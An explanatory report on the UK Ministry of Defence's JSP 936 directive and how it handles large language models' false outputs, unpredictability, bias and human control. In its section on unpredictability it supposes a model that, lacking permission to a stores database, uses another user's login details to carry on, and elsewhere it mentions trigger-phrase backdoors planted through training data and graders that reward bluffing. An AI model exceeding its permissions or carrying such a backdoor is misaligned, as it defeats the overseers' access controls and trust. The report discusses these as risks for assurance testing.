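# How JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's AI directive, treats the behaviour of large language models

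## What JSP 936 is and the terms needed to read it

The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) is the United Kingdom's main policy on how its armed forces, and the civil servants who work with them, develop and use AI. The directive has 209 numbered paragraphs and covers AI in systems ranging from autonomous vehicles to personnel software. It also covers large language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text, produce text themselves, and can operate other software when given tools. Most are foundation models, meaning large general-purpose models that others adapt to many uses. Large language models fit awkwardly into a policy on dependable systems because the same model may be used for tasks as different as summarising a report and drafting a plan, and in either task it may hallucinate, meaning present a false or invented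 output as if it were true.

"JSP" stands for Joint Service Publication, a set of rules or guidance that applies across British defence. Other JSPs cover health and safety, risk management and the quality of purchases. JSPs are policy, not legislation, but JSP 936 has considerable weight within the Ministry of Defence, which in October 2025 described Part 1 as the "principal policy framework" for adopting AI safely and responsibly.

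Paragraph 15 of the directive binds all Ministry staff at every stage of a system's life, from the first idea to disposal. Its list includes research scientists, requirements managers, trials units and end users, but not companies that sell AI to the Ministry. The rules affect those companies indirectly, through their customers in the Ministry. Paragraph 198 requires AI from outside to provide the same level of confidence as AI the Ministry builds itself, and paragraph 200 requires the teams that write the contracts to make suppliers demonstrate their competence.

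### "Must", "should" and the aiming point

The preface to JSP 936 uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for recommended good practice, which staff are to consider and apply as far as they can in context. JSP 936 uses both for the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which an AI system is designed to work and has been shown to work. Paragraph 38 only recommends that teams identify the ODD of AI in a digital system, but paragraph 177, on AI in use, makes a clear definition of the approved ODD compulsory. Many sentences contain neither verb, including some on what it means to understand an AI system, and the preface gives no rule for interpreting them.

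In the cover note, the Ministry of Defence calls the text "the aiming point or ideal end state", explaining that many of the supporting tools and frameworks were still in development. Organisations that cannot yet meet a requirement in full should "understand the risk and plan a route to compliance". This seems to allow them more time to comply rather than make the requirements optional, since the preface still defines "must" as compulsory and the note still expects them to plan for compliance. Paragraph 206 also limits this concession by forbidding the adoption of AI where the difficulties of assuring it present too much risk.

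### The five principles

The directive's detailed rules rest on five ethical principles, which the Ministry first published in a 2022 policy paper, "Ambitious, Safe, Responsible", and which paragraph 49 of the directive repeats word for word. Human-centricity means that teams must assess a system's good and bad effects on people over its whole life. Responsibility means that identifiable people are accountable for the system's outcomes and have defined means of controlling it. Bias and harm mitigation means that those in charge must act against unexpected or unintended biases and harms before they occur. Reliability means that systems must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure.

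The treatment of language models depends largely on the remaining principle, understanding. AI-enabled systems and their outputs "must be appropriately understood by relevant ...", and the system's design must include mechanisms that make this possible. The words "appropriately" and "relevant" leave a lot of room for interpretation about how much understanding is needed and who needs it.

The Ministry did not rank the five. Under paragraph 50, teams will almost always have to balance one against another, and what counts as good will vary by use. For the same reason, the directive has no list of approved or forbidden systems. According to the cover note, compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does.

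### Which language models are in scope

The Ministry of Defence deliberately describes AI loosely, as machines that perform tasks normally requiring human intelligence, especially when they learn from data how to do them. A diagram of typical techniques includes large language models by name. Because the description is so broad, the Ministry had to exclude some things from it, and paragraph 11 does this by example.

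JSP 936 applies to language models in human resources applications and to AI in decision support, which covers developing courses of action, allocating tasks between crewed and uncrewed forces, and planning logistics. It excludes openly available search engines, predictive text on commercial messaging services, and common office productivity tools, such as Microsoft's Copilot, "where the risk associated with the resulting material is low". Paragraph 11 describes its examples as non-definitive. The general guide is existing risk management, particularly whether the item was developed or bought to meet a specific Defence need.

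The condition on office tools depends on the material, not the software. Using Copilot to tidy the minutes of a routine meeting is outside the directive, but using it to draft part of a safety argument for a weapon would, on a plain reading, be inside it, although the licence, model and user might all be the same. The defence minister Luke Pollard (2025) stated in *Defence*, a written answer to a parliamentary question, that JSP 936 "mandates that all AI use cases address" safety, ethical and legal considerations, which is a little too broad given paragraph 11.

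Somebody therefore has to decide when the material stops being low risk. A footnote to the directive leaves users of the excluded tools responsible for using them properly, including maintaining security and checking the output. This still appears to be the arrangement, since Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reported on 13 November that, according to a Freedom of Information response, the Ministry leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information. If there is no central record of such use, at least for policy documents, then the person working on the document presumably judges the risk.

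The boundary will matter more as use of AI grows. In a June 2026 letter to all staff, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (Ministry of Defence, 2026), the then Defence Secretary, John Healey, and the Ministry's senior leaders encouraged everyone to use AI. They also set the aim of making the most advanced models available at every security classification as soon as possible.

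### Proportionality, tailoring and risk ratings

Staff should apply the directive's 209 paragraphs to a system within its scope in proportion to the maturity and nature of the application (paragraph 16). A laboratory prototype, for example, needs less documentation than a planning tool being prepared for use at a headquarters. The exception is the ethical principles, which are compulsory however immature the technology (paragraph 85).

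Tailoring, covered in paragraphs 17 and 18, is for requirements that a team cannot meet at all. The Ministry of Defence accepts that some AI applications will have such gaps and wants "a demonstrably responsible approach" to them. The team must assess the risk of departing from the requirement and then manage the additional risk. Commercial language models are an obvious example. Paragraph 202 makes it compulsory to assure and document the provenance of all training and testing data. That looks close to impossible for a model whose maker trained it on a large part of the public internet and has not disclosed the details, so a team that still wants the model would have to tailor.

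A risk rating determines how much risk is tolerable and who may tolerate it. Paragraph 86 requires an ethical risk assessment at the start of a project and again whenever changes to its scope or outputs suggest that the risk has changed. Each use case then receives an overall rating, which combines the impact of a risk with its likelihood. A single language model with several use cases may therefore have several ratings at once.

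| Ethical risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or Severe | The Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the Ministry's most senior civil servants, or ministers by exception |
| Major | A Defence-level body, such as the committees that approve requirements and investments |
| Moderate or Minor | The major part of the Ministry that runs the project (a "Top Level Budget" organisation, such as the Army), which may delegate |

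Paragraph 89 says that AI merits special attention when it is used in kinetic effects (the use of physical force) or in novel and contentious applications. Paragraph 90 requires a referral to the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, the Ministry's AI policy team, when the ethical risk warrants ownership at the top of the department.

The approval level depends on residual risk, which paragraph 88 of the directive defines as the risk that remains if the controls are in place and working as intended. For language models, that condition is far from certain to hold. Suppose the plan is for an analyst to compare every machine-written summary with the original document. That check may lower the rating from Major to Moderate, which moves the decision from a Defence-level committee to the organisation that wants the tool. The lower rating is based on the assumption that the analyst will make every comparison,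 but an analyst working at night with forty summaries waiting may not. The directive's vocabulary is also not quite consistent. Paragraph 104 requires project leaders to notify a senior officer of "medium or high risk" projects, but neither "medium" nor "high" appears on the rating scale.

That senior officer is the Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO), who answers for responsible AI in each major part of the Ministry. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a progress report on these officers, lists seventeen organisations that had nominated one, from the Royal Navy to the UK Hydrographic Office. RAISOs make sure that governance and escalation routes exist, but they do not test or certify systems. Each system's risk owner, the person who accepts and answers for the risk of using it, judges the evidence for that system. Under paragraph 6, the confidence supported by the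 evidence must match how much users rely on the system.

Assurance is the usual word for such evidence and the reasoning that connects it to a conclusion, which together give justified confidence in a system. An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is fit for a stated use.

### Part 2 and the question of a newer version

Everything so far comes from Part 1. Like some other JSPs, including *Defence policy for modelling and simulation (JSP 939)*, JSP 936 has two parts, a directive that staff must follow and guidance on how to comply with it. The Ministry of Defence planned to write Part 2 during 2024 and left some important material for it, including the framework for the ethical risk assessment. Outsiders can therefore see the levels of approval but not the detailed guidance for deciding which level applies to a given language model.

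Some form of Part 2 does exist. *Supporting Resources*, a web page for a set of AI ethics cards made with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry's research laboratory, gives its title as "Defence AI Ethical Risk Assessment Toolkit" and says it is not currently available to the public. A companion page, *The UK's AI Principles*, refers project teams to a "Five Question Primer" in its Appendix A. Other guidance has been published separately. According to Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, the Defence AI Centre (DAIC), the Ministry body that gives technical guidance on AI, published a practitioner's handbook in early 2026 with its legal and ethical part still unfinished.

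Part 1 was also internal at first. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) record that officials had "recently internally published" the JSP and were working to put Part 1 on the government website. The public text, Version 1.1, followed in November 2024, on the 13th according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. In the preface, the ministry promises to review the JSP at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026, or about six months earlier if counted from the internal version.

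As of 5 December 2026, a search finds no version later than 1.1 and no public copy of Part 2. Either may still exist, because the Ministry of Defence's *Joint Service Publication (JSP)* page warns that not all JSPs are on the government website. A review can also end without a new edition. In October 2025 the ministry wrote that the policy "will also be iterated" as the technology develops. In its June 2026 letter, it promised a new "Defence Strategic Approach to AI" and further work on the legal and ethical framework, but did not mention JSP 936. The government has since changed, and Cole and Wilkinson (2026) wrote in October, in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, that the new government had "doubled down on its ambitions for AI". People still work from the 2024 text. For example, *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) examines the practical difficulties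 of applying Part 1.

### Performance testing and propensity testing

Performance testing measures how well a system does a set task against a stated standard. Suppose a headquarters wants a language model to summarise long reports. The team might collect 500 reports, have experts mark the facts that a good summary of each must contain, run the model, and count how often it gets those facts right. If the standard is 95 per cent and the model scores 97, it passes. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) describes a broadly similar real measurement, in which researchers used GPT-4o to sort 1,200 Prime Minister's Questions into 21 policy topics and compared the results with labels from human coders. They also repeated the run five times without changing anything, to see how consistent the outputs were.

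Propensity testing measures what a model tends to do when it has several options. To test the summariser, the team would choose reports that give no source for some of their claims, instruct the model to supply a source for every claim, and count how often it invents one instead of writing that there is none. To test a model that operates software, the team might give it a task that runs into a restriction and count how often it works around the restriction instead of stopping.

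A model can do well on the performance test and still invent sources. If all 500 reports have proper references, the test never includes a claim without a source, so the 97 per cent result doesn't show what the model would do with one. The two kinds of test can overlap, though. If a team wrote "no more than one invented source in a thousand summaries" into its requirements, the propensity test would also be a performance test. The two kinds differ mostly in whether the tester starts from the task or from the things a model might do when the task leaves it a choice.

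The directive does not use the word "propensity". Paragraph 76 requires teams to define performance targets for the operating context and to demonstrate that they are met, with a level of confidence that fits the risk of failure. Teams choose the numbers themselves, which appears to be common practice. *Beyond accuracy* covers 37 UK and EU documents on assurance and concludes that they call for testing and oversight but leave important choices about measures and thresholds to providers and public bodies.

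The requirement that relevant people "appropriately" understand a language model can be read in two ways. On the performance reading, it is enough to know the model's measured performance and overall risk. On the propensity reading, propensity testing is also required, for some or all language models. No official ruling between the two readings has come to light, and neither has a known advocate.

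## What the directive says about false and unpredictable outputs

JSP 936 Part 1 refers to large language models or generative AI in six places, but only paragraph 37 describes how such models fail.

| Place | Content | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Figure 1 | "Large Language Models" in a diagram of typical techniques, near transformers and diffusion models | Illustrates what counts as AI |
| Paragraph 11 | Language models in human resources applications | Example of AI within scope |
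| Paragraph 37 | Credible errors by generative AI, including language models | Describes a risk |
| Paragraph 53 | The "fairly high" energy consumption of language models | Example of an environmental impact that teams should consider |
| Paragraph 84 | Language models as a tool for analysis in research the Ministry funds | Teams should disclose the use and analyse the risk to scientific rigour |
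| Glossary | The abbreviation "LLM" | Spells it out |

Two other passages seem to refer to such tools without naming the technology. One excludes Copilot and predictive text from the directive's scope. The other, a note under the foreword, states that "an AI/Human partnership" helped to produce the foreword and cover page, and that humans alone wrote the rest.

Part 1 does not use the terms "hallucination", "foundation model" or "propensity", and it uses "generative AI" only once. Its rules still apply to language models, but the Ministry wrote most of them for AI of every kind, so a team worried about invented sources has to work out its duties from general passages on reliability and performance. The practitioner's handbook that Whittaker summarises, which is separate from Part 1, may help. It has templates for "model cards", short documents that record a model's purpose, performance, risks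 and limitations, and a team could include a measured hallucination rate on one.

### "Credibly incorrect outputs"

JSP 936 says that errors in digital systems "may be more subtle" than those in robots and other physical machines, because digital systems' output is typically not physical (paragraph 37). Its example is "credibly incorrect outputs from generative AI", which may mislead operators into poor decisions.

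The word "credibly" matters because people are more likely to act on an error they believe. If a planner asks a model how much weight a bridge can bear and gets gibberish, the planner loses a few minutes looking the figure up elsewhere. If the model replies "40 tonnes" and cites an engineering survey that never took place, the planner may send the vehicles across. The Ministry's phrase is also slightly wider than "hallucination", because it covers a credible but incorrect summary that faithfully repeats a mistaken report.

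Paragraph 37 contains neither "must" nor "should", so it creates no duty of its own. The nearest recommendations are in paragraphs 42 and 43. Where a system gives an operator "advice", teams should identify alternative sources of information and their provenance, and include the influence of the AI's outputs in the risk analysis for the whole system. In the bridge example, the planner would know beforehand where to find a real survey.

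All of this assumes that a person sees the model's output before it takes effect. A footnote describes digital systems as more "open loop", meaning that the output does not go straight back into the system that supplies the AI's input. But a language model that operates software often issues a command, reads the result and issues another, so a false statement at one step can become the basis of the next before any operator sees it. The description of autonomous systems in paragraph 32 fits such a model better, since it covers systems that choose between courses of action without depending on human oversight. However, paragraph 29 presents robotic and autonomous systems as physical platforms that typically move. The Ministry concedes that the line between the two classes is blurred, so a team with a software agent would be wise to read the passages on both.

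### Why language models produce them

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes false statements to both main stages of training. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate the patterns in a very large body of text. The paper compares producing a valid statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. Any pretrained model can be used to do the easier task by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's rate of false statements must be at least about twice its error rate on the easier task, less some correction terms that are usually small.

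Models rarely make mistakes on facts that follow a pattern, such as spelling. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only learn one from its training text. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a pretrained model will hallucinate on at least 20 per cent of birthdays, even if every sentence in the text is true. Many facts that matter in defence are probably similar. For instance, the fuel consumption of one variant of a vehicle may appear in a single public document or in none.

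The second stage, post-training, makes the model more useful and often aims to reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still bluff afterwards because of how developers grade them. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore scores a tenth of a point on average, which is more than the model would get for admitting ignorance. In May 2025 the researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds that none of the four widely used benchmarks it examines gives credit for declining to answer.

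A Ministry team could repeat this mistake when choosing a model. If it compares two models by how many questions they answer correctly, the one that always guesses will tend to outscore an otherwise similar one that answers "I don't know" rather than guessing.

It is less certain how much the grading contributes to false outputs. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, missing knowledge and the reward for answering, but do not separate them by experiment. Its own experiment compares real but obscure items with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally poor at retrieving an answer in both cases, but the honest response differs. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) also treats the effect of rewards as a hypothesis, and proposes testing it by training models under randomly assigned reward schemes.

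Other explanations may hold at the same time. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a mathematical proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input, and evidence that the people who rate answers during post-training prefer answers that agree with them. But it also reports that larger models have usable internal signals of their uncertainty. The cause affects which remedy a project team needs. Giving the model the right documents helps if it lacks the facts, but if training has led it to answer regardless, the team also needs to check whether it indicates when the documents do not contain the answer.

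### What the labelling rule does

Paragraph 40 requires products such as documents and images to "clearly state that AI has been used in their production". For high-risk products, the Ministry of Defence also recommends that relevant information about the AI's development, use and assurance be available to the risk owner for decisions based on the product. Paragraph 39 separately requires the digital systems themselves to be identified as AI-based.

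A label gives readers a reason to be careful, but it does not reduce the number of errors, and the bare form that paragraph 40 requires does not help readers find them. A forty-page assessment with one machine-drafted paragraph may carry the same label as an assessment drafted entirely by a model. The note under the directive's own foreword, for example, states that AI helped with two parts of the document, but not which tool the authors used, what it contributed or how anyone checked it. Labels will probably also become less useful as AI use spreads, because if nearly every staff paper has one, readers have no reason to read a particular paper more carefully.

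Paragraph 84 is more demanding, but it is only a recommendation and applies only to research. For example, a team that used a language model to sort 2,000 interview answers into themes should disclose this and analyse the risk to the rigour of the work, such as by estimating how much wrongly sorted answers could have changed the findings. Paragraph 40 does not require or recommend such an analysis for an ordinary briefing.

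### How the directive handles unpredictability

The passages on unpredictability are more detailed and apply to all AI. In paragraph 28, the Ministry of Defence asks teams to weigh AI against existing technologies before adopting it, one reason being its potential for "unpredictable and opaque behaviour". A headquarters that wants a language model to sort incoming reports should therefore consider whether a keyword search would do. For components with a risk rating of Major or above, teams should record their reasoning and have it agreed through the governance chain.

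Paragraph 139 explains part of the difficulty. In traditional software, engineers can trace a requirement from what the whole system must do, through what the software must do, to how the software does it. If a payroll program rounds a sum down, they can find the line of code responsible and the requirement behind it. With machine learning, they often cannot trace the last step. "Summarise the report without adding anything" is a clear requirement, but nobody can point to the part of a language model that implements "without adding anything". The Ministry concludes that it is difficult to ensure such software meets its requirements. This difficulty and AI's "inherently unpredictable outputs" increase the risk and strengthen the case for a recorded comparison with other approaches.

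Under paragraph 73 of JSP 936, AI is reliable if its behaviour "meets the intended outcomes within acceptable performance criteria", even if its outputs are not entirely predictable. A model that summarises the same report twice could word every sentence differently and still be reliable, provided both summaries contain the facts that matter. Paragraph 74 says that nobody can guarantee error-free behaviour, even inside the operational design domain.

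Paragraph 75 then requires mitigations or measures that "constrain or bound the system's behaviours", so that teams can quantify the risks better. The constraints may be geospatial, temporal or functional. This list suits a drone better than a language model, which has no position to restrict. But a team can still set functional limits on a language model, such as giving it read-only access to files or making it choose from a fixed set of categories instead of writing freely. Such limits reduce the damage a model can do, but a model with read-only access can still misreport what it reads.

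These paragraphs give some support to both readings of the demand for understanding. The phrase "acceptable performance criteria" fits the performance reading. The duty to bound behaviour fits the propensity reading more easily, because a team can hardly choose good limits without some idea of what the model might do if there were none.

The firmest rule, in paragraph 206, is that teams must not adopt AI where the "assurance risk", meaning risk associated with the assurance process itself, is too great. The paragraph attributes this risk to features that typically make AI harder to assure than traditional software: imprecise requirements, reduced traceability, excessive complexity, "unpredictable specific behaviour" and adaptive behaviour. A language model that drafts plans from open-ended requests has most of these features, so the rule could in principle prevent its adoption. The rule's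 practical effect is hard to predict, because the Ministry gives neither a threshold nor an example of an application that would fail, and the next paragraph allows some systems to tolerate a level of wrong outputs.

### Three kinds of unpredictability

The directive uses "unpredictable" without distinguishing between random variation from run to run, sensitivity to prompt wording, and unexpected courses of action. In language models, these have different causes and need different tests.

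Random variation arises because a model calculates probabilities for the next piece of text and usually picks among the likelier ones partly by chance, so the same question can produce different answers. Setting a control called the temperature to zero makes the model choose the most probable piece each time, which should remove the variation but does not always. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), which compares models' judgements of invented words with human ones, reports some variation in cloud-hosted models even at zero. With the basic prompt, the older model GPT-4o gave the same answer in all three rounds for only 32 per cent of items in one experiment and 36 per cent in another. Chance is probably not the whole explanation, since a model that ran locally and should have had no random variation still gave consistent answers on only 49 to 58 per cent of items.

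A model's answer can also depend on how a question is worded, and removing randomness from its output would not fix this. "Can tanks cross this bridge?" and "Is this bridge safe for tanks?" might receive opposite answers, each the same on every run. Robustness, as described in paragraph 73 of the directive, concerns inputs outside the intended design, but both questions are well inside it. Paragraph 160 recommends that the data for independent verification cover the breadth of the operational design domain. That would include different phrasings only if the team considered phrasing when it defined the domain.

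A model may take a course of action that its users did not expect. Suppose a model is asked to update a stores database but lacks permission to open it. It might report the problem, or it might find another user's login details and carry on. If it used the login details every time, however the task was worded, its behaviour would be consistent but still alarming. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* describes a milder case, citing studies suggesting that models trained for long reasoning may try to use tools that are not available. Paragraph 32 of the directive comes closest to this problem when it notes that an autonomous system's individual actions may be unpredictable even when its overall activity is not. Repeating or rephrasing a question will not reveal such behaviour. That requires propensity testing, which examines what a model tends to do.

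*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google, tests how consistently 18 models answer 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four closely related versions. The best five models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try, but they averaged 85.8 per cent, with a range from 80.5 to 92.4, when they had to succeed consistently across repeated runs and related versions. They usually had the necessary ability, since all five scored 100 per cent when one success in four was enough.

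Some of this fall is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97 per cent of the time, with independent errors, will be right four times running only about 89 per cent of the time. The prompts are also harder for models than a random sample of easy tasks, because Kelly and colleagues built each family from a prompt that at least one of five test models had failed at least once. Visual perception accounts for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, so a tool that only summarises text may be more consistent than the headline figure suggests, and one that interprets photographs may be less consistent. The exam consists of single questions answered without tools, so it does not measure unexpected courses of action.

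Paragraph 76 leaves the choice of measure to the Ministry team, and that choice could decide whether a model passes. With a target of 95 per cent, all five leading models would pass on single tries, but none would pass on consistency.

### The minister's answer of June 2025

In June 2025 the Ministry of Defence was asked in Parliament what assessment it had made of how "non-deterministic" AI affects the validity of training simulations and operational planning exercises. Such AI can give different outputs for the same input. In his written reply of 25 June, *Armed Forces*, Pollard (2025) gave large language models as an example and described JSP 936 as "a robust framework" for risks around human control and unpredictability. He expected simulations and planning exercises to need robust assurance "so that outcomes remain valid and repeatable".

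The reply did not include an assessment. Its standard also appears stricter than the directive's, since paragraph 73 calls for acceptable behaviour and does not mention repeatability. The two standards are compatible if "outcomes" means the conclusions of an exercise and not the exact text a model produces. For example, ten runs of a logistics exercise might describe the enemy's moves differently but all show that the fuel runs out on the fourth day. But repeatability does not guarantee validity, because all ten runs could use the same invented figure for fuel consumption.

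A companion question asked how the Ministry was ensuring that intelligence products generated by AI were reproducible, trusted and secure. In reply, *Armed Forces* (Pollard, 2025) cited AI training for staff and common standards for intelligence analysis, which it said ensured objectivity, rigour and auditability. It did not directly address reproducibility. An auditable assessment records how the analyst reached it, but running the same model again might still lead to a different conclusion.

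### How civil guidance differs

On the day of the defence replies, Feryal Clark, the minister for AI and digital government, answered a question about non-deterministic AI in the wider public sector. Clark (2025) said in *Artificial Intelligence* that language models can produce "inaccurate or hallucinated outputs", which neither of Pollard's replies had mentioned. She attributed these outputs to the models' non-deterministic and probabilistic nature. That is only partly right, because a model with no randomness can still give the same false answer every time.

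Clark was describing the *Artificial Intelligence Playbook for the UK Government* (UK Government, 2025), published three months after the public version of JSP 936. The playbook lists "hallucination (confabulation)" among the limitations of generative AI. Under its guidance, teams should understand how to monitor and mitigate hallucinations and have a robust testing and monitoring process to catch them. Its acknowledgements include the Ministry of Defence among the departments that supported it, so JSP 936 is unlikely to omit the word "hallucination" because the Ministry was unfamiliar with the problem.

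The UK Government's *AI Insights*, guidance on generative AI last updated in December 2025, gives more detailed advice. It recommends that teams record prompts and responses and measure performance, "including hallucinations". It also recommends profiling any generative AI system "to evaluate the response behaviour", and requires this before any change of model. This is close to propensity testing, although the guidance does not specify which behaviours to look for.

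Under paragraph 25 of the directive, organisations that develop capabilities using AI "must review the latest government and commercial standards and guidance", including this guidance, and consider applying them even where they are optional. A defence team building on a language model must therefore consider measuring hallucinations and profiling the model's behaviour. It may decide against both, and paragraph 25 sets no test for whether the team's reasons are good enough.

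## What the directive says about bias and human oversight

Paragraph 69 of JSP 936 requires defence teams to analyse "data, AI learning algorithms and models" for unwanted bias that may cause unintentional harm, whereas measuring hallucinations is optional. This requirement is reasonable for a team that trains its own AI. But a team that buys a finished language model usually cannot see the training data or the details of the training, so it has to work out how much of the requirement it can meet.

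### Where the Ministry expects bias to come from

In paragraph 66, the Ministry of Defence calls unintended bias a common problem in AI and says it usually comes from the designers' subconscious biases or from skewed data sets. Suppose the Army trained a promotion tool on thirty years of its own records. The tool could learn to prefer men because most of the people promoted in those years were men.

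The Ministry is mainly concerned that bias could cause unfair treatment of groups or individuals. Paragraph 68 lists physical harm, psychological harm and discrimination based on protected characteristics (such as race and sex), but the list is not exhaustive. Paragraph 66 warns that unfair outcomes can occur even when a person makes the decision and the AI only informs it.

Paragraph 67 requires Defence organisations to create a culture in which people of any rank feel safe to discuss possible problems with an AI system. This could matter a good deal because a clerk who reads the output every day may notice a pattern before the project's leaders do.

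Bias can also be deliberate, and under paragraph 71 teams must still consider its ethical harms and mitigate them as appropriate. Some deliberate skew is useful. Paragraph 157 gives the example of a rare category, which may need more than its natural share of the training data for the model to recognise it. If one message in 10,000 reports a chemical attack, a team training a tool to sort messages would probably want many more such reports in its data.

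### What the buyer of a language model can do

The table applies the rules on bias and data to a language model whose maker does not disclose its training data. "Own data" means anything the Ministry team adds, such as test questions or documents for further training.

| Paragraph | Rule | Force | What the buyer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 | Analyse data, learning algorithms and models for unwanted bias | Must | Test the model's outputs and analyse its own data |
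| 157 | Show that data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate | Should | Own data only |
| 158 | Produce separate training, test and verification data | Must | Write new test questions, without knowing whether the training data contain similar ones |
| 159 | Check that the parts of a divided dataset resemble the whole | Should | Own data only |
| 160 | Collect verification data separately where possible | Should | Comply |
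| 161 | Assure and record where data came from, up to their use by the AI | Must | Own data only |
| 162 | Control versions of all data that influence the output | Must | Own data, plus a fixed model version if the supplier offers one |
| 163 | Take care to validate synthetic data | Should | Own data only |
| 202 | Assure and document the provenance of all training and testing data | Must | Own data only |

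Testing outputs covers only one of the three things to be analysed under paragraph 69, the model itself. The Ministry does not specify who must carry out the analysis, so a willing supplier could analyse its data and training methods and share the results. Otherwise the team would have to use the tailoring rules for the rest of paragraph 69.

Output tests are a weaker substitute for what paragraph 202 requires, and a buyer cannot comply with it by running more or better tests. The paragraph has three stated purposes. Tests can provide good evidence on one of these, whether the data were fit for purpose, because a model trained on unsuitable data will tend to do the task badly. They provide much less evidence on whether an adversary has planted a vulnerability. Someone who tampers with training data can make a model behave normally until a particular phrase appears, and a test without that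 phrase would find nothing wrong. Tests are almost no help with the third purpose, the Ministry's legal and ethical obligations, since a model can write excellent summaries even if its maker obtained the training text unlawfully.

Poor version control can also make test results unreliable. *Beyond accuracy* used a general name for GPT-4o, which the supplier can point to a newer version, instead of the name of a dated version. Some runs took place in April 2026 and the repeats in September, so the paper cannot separate the effect of different settings from changes in the model. A Ministry team that tests a model in spring and relies on it in autumn could have the same problem.

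### Testing outputs for unfair treatment

Researchers can test language models used in hiring with a well-established method that doesn't require seeing any training data. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) used pairs of fictitious job applicants with the same education, work history, age and gender. Only their names differed, with one distinctively Black and the other distinctively white by American standards. Each of 14 models played a hiring manager and answered "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a telephone interview. The study used four pairs for each of about 6,000 real American job advertisements, or 24,024 pairs per model.

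The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured white applicants by 2.12 percentage points, more than the 1.6-point gap in an earlier field experiment with large American employers. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black applicants, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. Two of those nine results lose statistical significance after a correction for the number of models tested. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men over women, by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve other models tested for gender bias favoured women, in one case by 5.80 points.

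Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training caused the reversal, though they did not test this. If they are right, the bias in the later models came from efforts to correct an older bias, which is not one of the two sources listed in paragraph 66. The Ministry partly anticipates this in the same paragraph, where it warns that AI designed to avoid human prejudices can still discriminate. The reversal is also a reason to test outputs even when the training data are available, because an analyst who found the usual prejudices in the data might well have predicted a gap in the wrong direction.

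A Ministry team could copy this design, but it would have to repeat the test for every model and version. OpenAI's models went from favouring white applicants (GPT-3.5-turbo) to slightly favouring Black applicants (GPT-4o-mini) to no clear gap (GPT-5.4-mini). The team would also need British names and its own job descriptions and prompt. Its invented applicants would be synthetic data, which paragraph 163 advises teams to validate because AI can respond to features a person would not notice.

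Above all, the team would need many more than 100 pairs. At the rates Gao and colleagues found for GPT-3.5-turbo, a trial with 100 pairs would produce about four in which only the white applicant got an interview and two in which only the Black applicant did, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

### Leanings that treat no group unfairly

Language models can also consistently favour one side of a question. *BiasLab* (2026) found that they do this on workplace matters such as remote working and gaps in employment. The models it tested uniformly favoured AI-assisted hiring, so it advises organisations not to rely on a language model's assessment when deciding whether to use AI to hire people. This bias does not directly harm any group of applicants, but a personnel branch that asked a model for a neutral summary of the evidence on AI-assisted hiring would get a slanted one.

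A model's leanings could matter more in military planning. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises with three models that newer ones have since replaced. LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini-2.5. Drinkall concludes that choosing a model also means choosing a level of legal and moral risk. The models were publicly available and had no military adaptation, so the figures are a poor guide to a purpose-built planning tool's behaviour. They still show that models can differ widely on the same task.

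Paragraph 69 seems broad enough to cover leanings such as a tendency to recommend force, because it concerns any unwanted bias that may cause harm. But a team that took its idea of bias from paragraph 66 might check a planning tool only for discrimination and not for this tendency.

### Meaningful human control

The Ministry's answer to most of these risks is to keep people in control. According to the cover note, its policy is grounded in "meaningful human control", exercised through "context-appropriate human involvement". The directive defines neither phrase, even in its glossary, but it is fairly clear that control is the aim and involvement is how people achieve it. The strongest statement is in a footnote on autonomous systems, which requires that there always be human involvement that "achieves meaningful human control" over the system's operation and effects.

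Involvement alone is therefore not enough. An officer who approves forty machine-written orders an hour without reading them is involved but has little control. But the phrase does not require a person to approve every output. A team might limit which files a model can open, stop it from sending messages outside the headquarters, and have a person review a sample of its work. If that leaves too little control, under the cover note the team should change the system or the wider arrangements around it.

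The working rules are spread over several chapters and differ in force.

| Paragraph | Rule | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 58 | State where people are involved, and who is ultimately responsible and accountable, for every agreed context of use | Must |
| 58 | Re-examine control and accountability when the context of use changes | Must |
| 125 | Analyse how functions are divided between people and AI | Must |
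| 42 | Identify alternative sources of information, and their provenance, where AI gives an operator "advice" | Should |
| 129 | Train users to understand the system's behaviour and limits and to calibrate their trust in it | Neither word; "critical" and "essential" |
| 130 | Consider users' need to calibrate their trust when analysing training needs | Should |
| 180 | Monitor the AI's performance during use | Must |
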